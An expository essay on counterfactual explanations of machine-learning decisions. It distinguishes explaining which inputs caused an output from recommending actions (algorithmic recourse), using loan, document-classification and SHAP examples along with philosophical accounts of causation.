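# Counterfactual explanation: what caused an output and what to do about it

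## What are the two questions, and how did they come to be merged?

A counterfactual explanation is a statement that a computer system's output would have been different if certain inputs had been different or absent. Researchers have used such explanations for document classifiers, medical risk scores, hiring filters and, more recently, the text that language models generate. Most of the literature, though, starts with the example of a bank loan. An applicant with an income of £30,000 asks for a loan, and the bank runs her details through a model and turns her down. The bank explains that she would have received the loan if her income had been £45,000.

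She may now want to know why the bank refused her and what she can do about it. The first is an *attribution question*: which parts of the input caused the system to give this output? The second is an *action question*: given that answer, what should someone do in the world? The sentence about £45,000 answers only the attribution question, though it seems to answer both. Whether it helps with the action question depends on facts outside the bank's model, such as whether and how she can raise her income, and what else about her would change in the process.

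A feature is one item of input, such as an applicant's income or a word in a document. An output is whatever the system returns, such as a label, a score or a page of text. A decision is what an organisation does with the output. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, point out that predicting a default is not the same as refusing credit, since a lender may accept a fairly risky borrower if the interest rate is high enough. An intervention means setting a variable to a value from outside and letting its effects on other variables follow. Overwriting the income figure on a copy of the application is an intervention that affects only the model's output. Changing the applicant's job is also an intervention, but it changes her hours and length of employment too.

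### One sentence for three purposes

The £30,000 example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which made the idea popular. At the time, scholars disagreed over whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Such a right would have been hard to put into practice because nobody knew how to describe the inside of a large model to a layperson, and companies did not want to reveal their trade secrets. Wachter and colleagues proposed reporting only how the decision depended on facts about the person, without describing the inside of the model. In their definition, a counterfactual explanation states that the system returned score *p* because certain variables had the values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, and that it would have returned *p*′ if those variables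 had been *v*₁′, *v*₂′ and so on and all other variables had stayed the same. Ideally, the explanation changes as little as possible.

They set three purposes for explanations of this kind: to help a person understand why a decision came out as it did, to give her grounds to contest it, and to show her what could change so that she gets the result she wants in future, assuming the model stays as it is. Only the first belongs wholly to the attribution question, because the other two concern what she can do.

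In their conclusion, one statement serves all three purposes. It gives low income as the reason for the refusal. The applicant can contest the refusal if the bank had the wrong figure on file. The statement also provides what they call limited "advice" (their quotation marks) on how much more income would have been enough.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell knew that a counterfactual was weaker as advice than as a reason. Their method uses no causal model, and they concede that it naively treats variables as independent. They defend this partly on the grounds that people can use an explanation to check their own data for mistakes, which can reasonably be treated as independent. If a clerk mistypes an income, nothing else in the file changes. This defence applies to contesting a decision but not to advice about what to change. They warn that a counterfactual may be a poor guide to behaviour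 if changing one attribute unexpectedly changes others, as when a new career brings a new income. They add that this does not affect its value for understanding the past decision.

One demonstration by Wachter and colleagues shows that an explanation can serve one purpose and fail at another. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average and their score on the law school entrance exam, the LSAT. For one black student with a below-average prediction, the explanation was that the prediction would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the LSAT and had been white. This is informative about the model and is evidence of possible discrimination, though Wachter and colleagues note that it does not by itself prove illegal discrimination. But half of it is useless as advice, because the student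 cannot change race.

Huang and Grote (2026) make a general argument from cases like these in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. Someone who wants a better decision next time looks ahead and accepts the present decision as sound, while someone who contests a decision looks back and suspects an error. In their example, an employer would have hired a job applicant, Kenji, if he had had one more year of experience, and also if he were white. Kenji can gain experience, but the effect of his race gives him a reason to demand a review. Because the features a decision-maker should not use tend to be ones that people cannot easily change, Huang and Grote conclude that no single explanation can be expected to serve both purposes.

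In the original loan example, the bank may have recorded the applicant's income wrongly, and the applicant may also be able to raise it, so one sentence about income could cover both possibilities. A good deal of later work took this convenient example as typical.

### How later work merged the questions

Part of the merging is visible in the mathematics. Write *x* for the applicant's features, *f* for the model and *y*′ for the output she wants. Wachter and colleagues search for the nearest alternative set of features, *x*′, that produces it:

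minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) = *y*′

where *d* measures how far apart two sets of features are. Recourse, a person's ability to obtain a better decision from a system by acting, has a different unknown. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of models whose predictions influence the thing they predict, gives the usual notation: an action *a* turns the applicant *x* into *a*(*x*), at some cost. The search is then

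minimise cost(*a*; *x*) subject to *f*(*a*(*x*)) = *y*′

If people could change each feature without affecting the others, and effort were measured by distance alone, the two searches would have the same solution and wouldn't need separate names. Anyone who accepts those assumptions, knowingly or not, will find the distinction pedantic. The same survey notes in a footnote that the specialised literature uses "counterfactuals" and "algorithmic recourse" interchangeably. A footnote in a survey of a neighbouring field is weak evidence on its own, but there is stronger evidence.

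Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, reviewed 39 papers that propose ways of generating these explanations. They give the example of Alice, whose bank refuses her a mortgage and who wonders why, and what she can do differently. They suggest that the answer to the first question might be that her credit score was too low, and they assign that sort of answer to more traditional methods of explanation. A counterfactual explanation addresses the second question by suggesting that she might raise her income by $10,000, get a new master's degree, or do some combination of the two. They say that counterfactual explanations do not explicitly answer the "why" part of a decision and instead provide suggestions, although understanding why had been first on the list of purposes three years earlier.

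Their review also describes how this happened. Researchers added conditions to the search for the nearest alternative. The alternative should change only features that a person can change, and preferably few of them. It should also resemble real people in the training data and respect known causal relations, for instance that a new degree takes time and so makes the applicant older. Each condition improves the advice, but none makes the result a more accurate account of the refusal. The first can make the account less complete, because if Alice's age tipped the decision, a search that cannot change age will never report it. Others had earlier separated recourse from counterfactual explanation because only recourse takes into account whether a person can make the change. Verma and colleagues say the difference "has blurred" because newer methods of explanation do so too.

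They go further and say that the counterfactual guarantees the outcome Alice wants as long as the classifier stays the same. The bank's model will approve an application with those exact features, but that doesn't guarantee that any particular thing Alice might do to acquire them will get her approved.

An example in *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (2023) makes the same slide from explanation to advice. In it, Greene, Martens and colleagues describe counterfactual explanations as "providing recommendations for actions". A hiring system rejects a candidate, and the explanation is that the candidate would have got an interview if the CV had included Python, a programming language. Greene and colleagues read this as showing that learning Python can improve the chance of recruitment. But the explanation covers only the word on the CV, while learning Python would presumably take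 months of study. They later grant that not every counterfactual explanation gives the person a feasible path, and they reserve the word "recourse" for those that do. Sofie Goethals, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, is also the lead author of a 2026 paper that criticises the confusion.

### Three ways of separating them

The clearest early warning came from researchers who had approached the subject through documents rather than loans. Before Wachter and colleagues wrote, David Martens and Foster Provost had explained a document's classification by finding words whose removal changed it. No refused applicant was waiting for advice, so the natural question was what had caused the label. Fernández-Loría and colleagues (Provost among them) extended this approach to decisions in general, and they say that it explains a system's behaviour "in a narrow causal sense", by identifying which input caused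 the system to decide as it did. That is easier to establish than most causal claims, because anyone with access to the system can change an input, rerun the system and look at the output. They add that the result does not necessarily tell us anything about causes outside the computer, such as those in the processes that generated the data. A test on the bank's model can establish that a low recorded income caused a refusal, but not that low incomes cause defaults, or what would happen to this applicant's finances if she changed jobs.

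Amir-Hossein Karimi and his co-authors came from the side of the applicant. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, objected that counterfactual explanations tell people where they need to get to "but not how to get there". The follow-up, by Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, supplies the most worked-out version of the distinction. A 28-year-old software engineer applies for a mortgage and the bank denies it. She asks why, and what she can do to get the loan in the future. The survey calls an answer to the why a *contrastive explanation*, since people who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened rather than something else they had expected. An answer to what she can do is a *consequential recommendation*. It then rewrites her questions so that the difference is plain:

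- "What profile would have led to receiving the loan?"
- "What actions would have led me to develop this profile?"

Contrastive explanations and consequential recommendations are both counterfactual, which partly explains why people confuse them. They differ in how far back along the chain of causes the answer has to reach. A contrastive explanation involves intervening on the model's inputs, where changing one input leaves the others as they were, so it requires knowing only how the model turns inputs into outputs. A consequential recommendation involves intervening on the world, where changing one variable can affect others before any of them reaches the model. It therefore requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable in the world depends on the others. Observational data alone cannot determine such a model. One also has to assume that the world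 is stable enough that what would have worked last year will work now. A recommendation that works implies a contrastive explanation, since it leads to a profile that gets the loan, but the profile does not imply any way of reaching it.

Their wording has a drawback. It turns "Why was I rejected the loan?" into a question about a successful profile, which already concerns the outcome the applicant wants. Fernández-Loría and colleagues stay closer to the original question by asking which inputs drove the refusal. In the loan example the answers are nearly the same, since one is income and the other is a higher income, and the survey's wording has the advantage of making both questions precise enough for a computer to work on. Karimi and colleagues tabulated more than fifty technical papers on recourse and found that the vast majority generated contrastive explanations. They also name several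 works that had inferred recommended actions directly from such explanations.

Researchers still use these terms. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) introduces the subject with them, using the example of another refused borrower, a homeowner called Mario who wants to renovate. But researchers disagree about what applicants should receive. For Karimi and colleagues, a person has recourse only when she has answers to both questions. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) think the turn towards actionable explanations was a mistake and is open to ethical abuse, and that explanations should aim at understanding.

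In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) apply the method to language models to identify the parts of a prompt that cause a given kind of output. They make the most direct complaint in a footnote, where they write that the literature "sometimes confounds" what in the input caused an output with what anyone can do in the real world given that answer. "Sometimes" understates the problem, since a widely used review had assigned counterfactual explanations to the second question more or less by definition. In the main text, they call their own explanations an analysis tool and say that what to do about the results always remains a further question.

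The answer to that further question depends heavily on who is asking. The applicant can look for better-paid work or appeal. A developer who learns that income caused the refusal can check the training data or change the model. The writer of a prompt can reword it. Even people who work on the same system can do different things about an output. Goethals and colleagues remark that a first-rate AI engineer has more options than a business developer building a product on a language model.

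## How does one find which inputs caused a decision?

One can find which inputs caused a decision by removing part of the input and rerunning the system. *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014) developed this test on data from a firm that helped advertisers keep their ads off pornographic web pages. A classifier scored each page by its words and labelled it adult or non-adult. Staff at such a firm have to explain to customers why the system blocked a page, and its developers have to find the classifier's mistakes.

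The main classifier in the study was linear, meaning it gave each word a weight and added up the weights of the words on the page. The vocabulary had 73,730 words, and Martens and Provost found that a list of the 2,000 heaviest would not explain even half of the pages labelled adult. So they explained one page at a time, by finding a set of words whose removal changed the label when removing only some of them did not. On one page the set was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". Removing all six took the score from 1.05 to just below the threshold of zero. Many adult sites open with a page that greets visitors and asks them to confirm their age, which would explain why "welcome" and "enter" are in the set.

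Some explanations exposed errors. The classifier had wrongly labelled one page as adult, and removing just the words "searches" and "airline" reversed the label. Neither word has much to do with pornography, so a developer would have reason to check the training pages that contained them.

### The general definition

Fernández-Loría and colleagues extended the test from words to features of any kind. Let *I* be the input, *C* the system and *c* its decision. For a set of features *E*, let *I*′(*E*) be a copy of the input in which every feature in *E* has a replacement value that someone chose beforehand. Then *E* explains the decision if

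*C*(*I*′(*E*)) ≠ *c*, and

*C*(*I*′(*E*′)) = *c* for every proper subset *E*′ of *E*.

The first condition makes the set causal, because replacing all its features changes the decision, and the second makes it irreducible, because replacing only some of them does not. Without the second condition, the entire application form would count as an explanation for most refusals. An irreducible set need not be the smallest one. For example, one of the adult pages had both a four-word and a six-word explanation, and neither contained the other.

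Fernández-Loría and colleagues tried the definition on 71,938 loans from Lending Club, a platform where individuals fund each other's loans. They trained a model to predict default from twelve features and simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 23%. One refused applicant had asked for $28,000. Using average values as replacements, they found six explanations for her refusal. One contained only the loan amount, which was $16,122 above average. Another contained her annual income and the length of her credit history, which were both below average. Replacing only one of those two would not have changed the decision.

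Wachter and colleagues look for a nearby profile that gets the loan. Fernández-Loría and colleagues instead fix the replacement values in advance, which gives them a list of features. The list shows that the loan amount caused the refusal, but not how large a loan the lender would have approved. They acknowledge that an applicant may care more about that maximum, and that finding it requires searching for a nearby profile, as Wachter and colleagues do.

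### Searching for explanations

With three features there are only seven sets to test, but a page with 100 different words has more than 10³⁰. Clever programming can't remove this difficulty in general. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) analyzes a closely related problem, in which removal means averaging over a data set. It shows that for a single decision by a neural network or an ensemble of decision trees, no algorithm can find an irreducible set in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

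Martens and Provost therefore used a heuristic search, and Fernández-Loría and colleagues generalised it. It needs a system that computes a score before it decides, as most classifiers do. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Record the decision and its score, and start a list of candidate sets that holds only the empty set.
2. Take from the list the set with the lowest score, which is the one that has moved furthest away from the original decision. Replace its features and run the system.
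3. If the decision is still the same, form larger sets by adding each remaining feature in turn. Discard any that contain an explanation already on file, score the others and put them on the list.
4. If the decision has changed, test every subset of the set, and save the smallest one that also changes the decision as an explanation.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the list is empty or after 30 rounds.

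For linear classifiers, Martens and Provost proved that the first explanation the search finds is as small as any that exists. The contributions of the words add up, so removing the largest first gets the score below the threshold in the fewest steps. This is not guaranteed for other models. With a limit of 30 words per explanation, the search found an explanation for 84% of the test pages with the linear classifier and 82% with a nonlinear one. Finding the first explanation took about three seconds on average for the linear classifier and almost three minutes for the nonlinear one, mainly because each run of the nonlinear model took longer.

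### An example with three features

A small example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues shows how the definition works. A system has three features, A₁, A₂ and A₃, all equal to 1 in the case at hand, and removing a feature means setting it to 0. The score is

A₁ + A₂ + 10·A₁·A₃ + 10·A₂·A₃

and the decision is positive if the score is at least 1. With all three features present, the score is 22. One can check every possible removal by hand:

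| Features removed | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | Positive |
| A₁ | 11 | Positive |
| A₂ | 11 | Positive |
| A₃ | 2 | Positive |
| A₁, A₃ | 1 | Positive |
| A₂, A₃ | 1 | Positive |
| A₁, A₂ | 0 | Negative |
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 0 | Negative |

Only the last two removals change the decision, and the last is reducible because it contains the one above it. The only explanation is therefore {A₁, A₂}. A₃ never affects the decision, because the score is already at least 1 if A₁ or A₂ is present, and any product involving A₃ is zero if both are removed.

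To find this answer, the algorithm starts by removing A₃, which lowers the score more than removing either of the other features. It then also removes A₁, which brings the score down to 1, and A₂, which brings it to 0 and changes the decision. It doesn't drop A₃ from the explanation until step 4, when it tests the subsets. The score is a useful guide for the search, even though the feature with the largest effect on it turned out to be irrelevant here.

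### Explaining a score and explaining a decision

Many tools give each feature an importance score instead. The best known is SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players. To compute them, start with every feature removed, put the features back one at a time and note how much the model's score rises each time. The rise depends on the order, so one takes the average over all orders. For *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

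φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that leave out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* are present. Three features have six orders:

| Order of return | Rise from A₁ | Rise from A₂ | Rise from A₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| A₁, A₃, A₂ | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| A₂, A₁, A₃ | 1 | 1 | 20 |
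| A₂, A₃, A₁ | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| A₃, A₁, A₂ | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| A₃, A₂, A₁ | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 10 |

A₃ ranks as the most important feature, with a value of 10 against 6 for each of the others. This is a reasonable account of the score, since removing A₃ alone takes away 20 of the 22 points. But the decision depends only on whether the score reaches 1, and A₃ makes no difference to that. If a lender ranked its reasons for a refusal by these importance values, the top reason could be a feature that had nothing to do with the refusal.

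The obvious repair is to compute Shapley values for the decision itself, counting a positive decision as 1 and a negative one as 0. This does bring A₃ down to zero. Fernández-Loría and colleagues then show that it leaves a second problem, by comparing three scoring rules with the same threshold:

| Scoring rule | Shapley values for the decision | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ + A₂ + 10·A₁·A₃ + 10·A₂·A₃ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {A₁, A₂} |
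| A₁·A₂ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {A₁}; {A₂} |
| A₁ + A₂ − 2·A₁·A₂ − A₁·A₃ − A₂·A₃ + 3·A₁·A₂·A₃ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {A₁}; {A₂}; {A₃} |

The Shapley values are the same in every row. Under the first rule, changing the decision requires removing both A₁ and A₂, while under the second, removing either is enough. Under the third, removing A₃ alone would also change the decision, although its Shapley value is zero. A₃ helps the positive decision in some orders and hurts it in others, and these effects cancel out in the average.

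Fernández-Loría and colleagues invented these rules to make a point, but they found the same behaviour in the loan data. For another refused applicant, they let only the loan amount and annual income vary. Replacing either one with its average would have reversed the refusal, and SHAP gave each a weight of 0.5. They then made the simulated lender stricter by 2.5 percentage points. Reversing the refusal now required both changes, but the weights were still 0.5 and 0.5. The weights therefore don't show an applicant whether asking for a smaller loan would be enough.

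*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) reviews cases where SHAP's definition produces misleading scores even for a model's raw output, with no threshold involved. In one, a model has two features that can each be 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is always 1. If the first is 0, the output is 3/2 or −1/2, depending on the second. When both features are 1, the output can change only if the first feature changes, yet the first feature's SHAP score is 0 and the second's is 1/4.

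This happens because SHAP handles an absent feature by averaging the output over its possible values. The average over all four inputs is 3/4. Fixing the first feature at 1 raises the average by 1/4, to 1. If the second feature is fixed first, the average is 5/4, and fixing the first then lowers it by 1/4, to 1, which cancels the earlier rise. Létoffé and colleagues blame the way SHAP defines *v*, and they propose a replacement based on a logical definition of which features are sufficient for an output. Their replacement addresses irrelevant features that receive weight, but it would presumably still give A₁ and A₂ equal weights under the first two rules in the table, because Shapley values treat interchangeable features alike.

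Importance scores are still useful to someone like a risk analyst who wants to know what drives a predicted probability rather than a decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues say that SHAP's designers did not build it to explain decisions. They also object that SHAP's rankings can vary from run to run when there are many features, because it relies on sampling. This objection is weaker, since the ranking stabilized in their own test once they took eight times as many samples.

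### What takes the place of a removed feature?

Deleting a word from a page changes its frequency to zero in the classifier's input. But setting an income to zero would make a loan application worse, so this method could never identify low income as the cause of a refusal. Most models also require a value for every feature. Removing evidence therefore usually means replacing a feature's value with another, which someone has to choose.

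Many methods share this problem. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 existing explanation methods, including SHAP, all simulate removing features. The methods differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they examine and how they summarise the results. Some substitute zeros or default values, some blur part of an image, and others average over many possible values. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc mask words in prompts to language models. Tabular data rarely has a neutral value to substitute, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods, warns that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally shift the attribution.

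Fernández-Loría and colleagues think the right choice depends on who wants the explanation. A manager who asks why the system rejected an application may be content to hear that the applicant's income was below average, so the mean will do. That kind of comparison may not satisfy the applicant, because a short credit history, for example, is normal for a 20-year-old borrowing for tuition, and comparing it with the average borrower's is not very informative. For applicants who want guidance, Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest values that match those of similar people whom the lender approved. They estimated these values by fitting regressions to the approved applicants' data, predicting each feature from the other eleven.

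The applicant who wanted $28,000 went from six explanations to one, her income. She had asked for $16,122 more than average but only $123 more than the regression predicted for someone like her. Her income was $9,065 below average but $32,568 below the prediction. The other applicant, who had two ways of reversing the refusal, went from fifteen explanations to one, also income. He had one more open credit line than average but one fewer than similar approved applicants, so the difference changed from positive to negative.

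Both sets of explanations are correct, because they answer different questions. One explains why the lender refused her when it would have approved someone with an average loan, and the other explains why it refused her when it approved people who otherwise look like her. Covert and colleagues argue that only one way of removing features is consistent with the axioms of probability, which is to average over the values the removed features are likely to take given those that remain. That is a good reason to prefer this method for measuring how much information a feature carries, but it doesn't settle whether an applicant should be compared with all borrowers or only with successful ones.

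The replacement values meant for applicants aren't advice either. A third applicant's only explanation was that her income was $85,302 less than expected. She can do little with that figure, and a smaller rise might have been enough, but the method tests only the one replacement value. The test can also miss features. The applicant who wanted $28,000 had a debt-to-income ratio slightly better than average, so replacing it with the average could not have helped her, even though lowering it further would presumably have reduced her predicted risk.

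### Letting the purpose guide the search

The basic search favours short explanations, which may be of little use to the person who receives them. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a system that warns a man that he is at high risk of a heart attack, but would not have warned him if he were a woman. Being male is a good explanation of the warning, but it gives him no guidance about what to do.

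Their solution is to attach a cost to changing each set of features. Instead of taking the set with the lowest score, the search takes the one with the largest value of

( *f*(*I*) − *f*(*I*′(*E*)) ) / cost(*I*, *E*)

where *f* is the score. This is the drop in the score per unit of cost. If changing sex has an infinite cost, the search never selects it, however much it affects the score. It turns instead to combinations of cheap changes, such as several daily habits.

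The cost function brings the question of what to do into a method built for attribution. It changes which sets the search reaches before it stops, but not the test itself, so every set that passes is still causal and irreducible. A man who sees only the explanation about his habits has a true account of one way the warning depended on his data, but that account leaves out his sex. A search limited to changeable features would similarly leave out Alice's age.

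Costs can also represent things other than effort, such as how obscure an input is. In another study, Fernández-Loría and colleagues simulated a firm that used people's Facebook Likes to guess who was over 50 and sent them an advertisement. The shortest explanations often contained obscure pages, so the researchers gave popular pages a lower cost. This changed one user's explanation from two pages, including "The Hollywood Gossip", to four that more people would recognise, including Pink Floyd and "American Idol". The second explanation is longer but probably easier to understand.

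### Several explanations, or none

A decision often has more than one explanation. The Facebook system targeted a 34-year-old, and removing just one of his Likes, whether for Paul McCartney, Elvis Presley, Neil Young, Leonard Cohen or a page called Brain Pickings, would have prevented this. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, although the explanations here are compatible.

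Fernández-Loría and colleagues do not regard having several explanations for one decision as a serious drawback, because one can rank them by relevance. That works well if whoever ranks them has the recipient's interests at heart. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes the opposite case, where the provider has an incentive to pick the explanation that suits itself. A lender could tell the applicant who requested $28,000 that she had asked for too much, and never mention her income. Wachter and colleagues had already suggested giving people several different counterfactuals. Huang and Grote go further and propose letting people query the model repeatedly themselves, since no procedure produces a single counterfactual sufficient for contesting a decision. They admit that this could let outsiders reconstruct the model, and that people may not know which evidence to look for.

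Redundant causes are harder to find. In the three-feature example, A₁ and A₂ are each enough to keep the decision positive, so removing either one alone has no effect. Someone who tested each feature separately would conclude that nothing had caused the decision. *Stop Removing Stopwords* (2026), a study of how deleting common words affects the classification of US Supreme Court opinions, scored the removal of each word individually. It lists as a limitation that this design cannot detect words that matter only in combination.

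In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) explain the logic behind such cases by distinguishing minimal sets of features that guarantee the output, whatever the other features are, from minimal sets that can change the output if their values vary. Each set of the second kind must share at least one feature with every set of the first kind, since otherwise some guarantee would remain intact. Under the first scoring rule, A₁ and A₂ each guarantee a positive decision, so one has to remove both to change it. Under the rule A₁·A₂, only the two together guarantee it, so removing either is enough. The more independent guarantees a decision has, the more features one may have to remove. One page that Martens and Provost studied had so much evidence of adult content that the search found no explanation of fewer than 40 words.

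Removing inputs cannot explain a default decision, which is one a system makes in the absence of evidence for anything else. For example, a card company lets a payment through unless something about it suggests fraud, and a page counts as non-adult unless its words suggest otherwise. If an ordinary payment goes through, the only explanation is that there was not enough evidence to stop it. For this reason, both groups of researchers concentrate on non-default decisions. Which decision is the default can depend on the replacement values. In the loan study, moving features to the average turned refusals into approvals, so refusal was the decision that needed evidence. If every feature had been replaced with zero instead, removal would have moved applicants toward having no income and no credit history, and it would have explained few refusals.

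Default decisions do have explanations when evidence for the default has cancelled evidence against it. A card company might approve a foreign payment that it would have flagged if the customer had not reported a trip abroad. Martens and Provost found the same pattern in all 46 adult pages that their classifier had wrongly labeled harmless. Removing "watch" and "bikini" from one of these pages changed its label to adult.

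## Is a cause not simply something one could change?

Some philosophers would say that the attribution question and the action question are the same. According to *manipulability theories* of causation, a cause is something one could change to change its effect, so calling low income the cause of a refusal means that changing the income would change the decision. James Woodward's *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes this as a common-sense idea popular with scientists and statisticians, although philosophers were long unsympathetic to it. If it is right, an applicant who knows why the bank turned her down also knows what to change.

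### One accident, three causes

The British philosopher R. G. Collingwood held an early and radical version of this view. In *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), he imagines a car that skids on a corner, hits the kerb and overturns. For the driver, the cause was taking the corner too fast. For the county surveyor, it was a fault in the road, and for the manufacturer, a fault in the car's design. Each names something they could do something about. Popa (2016), in *Collingwood and Manipulability-based Approaches to Causation*, quotes Collingwood's remark that "for a mere spectator there are no causes", meaning that the accident has no cause for a person who could do nothing about any of these things.

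If a cause were simply something one could change, the cause of a bank's refusal would depend on who was asking. For the applicant it might be her income, for a developer the training data, and for a manager the risk threshold. Being male would not be a cause of the heart attack warning for the man who received it, but it might be for a developer who could drop sex from the inputs.

But Collingwood thought "cause" had other meanings too. It can mean a motive for a deliberate act, as when a forecast of snow causes someone to cancel a trip. In its practical sense, it means something we can produce or prevent in order to produce or prevent something else. In its scientific sense, it means an event that leads to another regardless of what anyone wants. In *On the So-Called Idea of Causation* (1938, reprinted in an epidemiology journal in 2014), he argued that philosophers since Kant had confused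 the practical sense with the scientific one. He proposed keeping "cause" for motives, and speaking of means and ends in practical matters and of laws and their instances in science.

So the philosopher who tied causes most closely to action also wanted different words for what people can use to get a result. An applicant who asks how to get a loan is asking about means and ends. Popa reads Collingwood's three senses as three kinds of explanation, not as a theory of what causation is. If that reading is correct, the driver and the surveyor want different explanations of the accident and do not disagree about it. The applicant and the developer differ in much the same way.

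### Taking people out of the definition

Peter Menzies and Huw Price (1993) turned the idea into a definition: *A* causes *B* if bringing about *A* would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about *B*. One of the two standard objections described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that the definition is circular, because "bringing about" is itself a causal notion. Menzies and Price answered that we know what it is to bring something about from our own experience of acting, before we have any general idea of causation.

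The other complaint is that the definition ties causation too closely to what humans can do. Friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, even though no one can move a continental plate. Menzies and Price replied that we recognise such causes because they resemble things people can manipulate, such as a seismologist's model of the plates. Woodward objects that a small model may leave out processes that matter at full scale, so the model would have to resemble the plates in what causes what, and causation is what the definition was supposed to explain.

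Another difficulty, more relevant to the loan, is that a free action can produce a result without showing that the thing acted on caused it. Low air pressure makes a barometer fall and also brings storms. If someone checks the air pressure and freely chooses to set the barometer's needle to match, storms will still follow low readings, though the needle does not cause them. Similarly, a doctor who gives patients a useless drug can help them recover because being treated encourages them, even though the drug itself has no effect.

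Woodward's answer was to replace free action with a more exact notion of intervention. *From Handles to Interventions* (2014), the title of his commentary on Collingwood's paper, is a fair description of the change. To find out whether *X* causes *Y*, one considers an intervention that meets four conditions:

1. It alone sets the value of *X*, and *X*'s usual causes no longer have any influence.
2. It does not affect *Y* by any route that bypasses *X*.
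3. Nothing that causes the intervention affects *Y* by a route that bypasses *X*.
4. It leaves every other cause of *Y* unchanged, except those on the path from the intervention through *X* to *Y*.

Setting the needle to match the air pressure breaks the third condition, and giving the useless drug breaks the second. None of the conditions involves people, so a natural event can count as an intervention, and an intervention doesn't have to be something anyone could carry out. In Woodward's example, perhaps no physically possible process could alter the moon's pull without disturbing the tides in some other way. He still counts the moon's pull as a cause of the tides, because we can use Newton's theory to work out what would happen to them if the pull alone were different.

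This makes causation objective, but it considerably weakens the original objection. Collingwood identifies causes by what a person can do, so his causes are always things someone can act on. Woodward allows causes that no one can change, so Alice's age can be a cause of her bank's decision.

### Naming the variables

Woodward defines an intervention on *X* only with respect to a particular *Y*, so a claim that income caused a refusal is incomplete until one says which income and which outcome. If *X* is the income recorded in the file the bank's program reads, and *Y* is the program's output, then overwriting that figure in a copy of the file and rerunning the program meets all four conditions. The new figure replaces whatever the applicant wrote, and everything else in the file stays the same.

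Taking a better-paid job breaks the second condition, as giving the useless drug did, because it also changes her length of employment, which may affect the output through another box on the form. It is a valid intervention on her job, but not on her recorded income with respect to the output.

The objection starts from the claim that if *C* causes *E*, then manipulating *C* "in the right way" will change *E*. For Woodward, the right way is to change *C* without directly changing anything else. People can rarely change one thing in their own lives this way, though they can in a computer file.

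Interventionists also have the vocabulary to state the difference. In a definition from his 2003 book that Popa quotes, Woodward calls *X* a *direct cause* of *Y*, within a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on *X* changes *Y* while separate interventions hold all the other variables fixed. *X* is a *total cause* if intervening on *X* changes *Y* when the other variables are free to respond. Suppose that *X* affects *Y* directly with strength *a*, and that it also affects *Z* with strength *b*, which in turn affects *Y* with strength *c*. If the relations are linear, the direct effect of *X* on *Y* is *a* and the total effect is

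*a* + *bc*

If *a* = −*bc*, the two routes cancel, and *X* is a direct cause of *Y* without being a total cause. The removal test finds direct causes of an output, since it replaces some inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. An applicant deciding whether to change jobs needs to know the total effect of the change, as well as whether anyone will hire her and whether she wants the work.

### Causes of effects and effects of causes

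Statisticians draw a related distinction, which Gelman (2010), in *Causality and Statistical Learning*, traces to John Stuart Mill in 1843. One can ask what caused something that happened (the *causes of an effect*), as in "Why did the bank refuse me?", or what would follow from something one could do (the *effects of a cause*), as in "What would happen if I changed jobs?"

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, argued that theory should begin with the effects of causes because only they have an exact definition. Let *u* be a unit, such as a patient or a pupil, and let *t* and *c* be two treatments it could receive. The effect of *t* on *u*, compared with *c*, is

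*Y*ₜ(*u*) − *Y*꜀(*u*)

where the two terms are the outcomes that *u* would have under each treatment. The cause of a given effect, by contrast, is always open to revision. Holland gives the example of disease. We say that bacteria cause it until we learn that their toxins do, and then that certain chemical reactions do, and so on without end.

Gelman and Imbens (2013), in *Why ask Why?*, see more value in "why" questions, though they agree that such questions generally have no well-defined answer, even for someone with all possible data. They regard them as a sign that our understanding of the world is incomplete. If a map shows an unexpected number of cancers in one town, the reason may be a carcinogen, a difference between the people who live there and those who don't, or chance. Asking why prompts researchers to propose such factors, and they can then study the effect of each one. Imbens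 (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, finds it curious that explicit "why" questions are missing from the causal queries listed in *The Book of Why*, a popular account of causal inference by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie.

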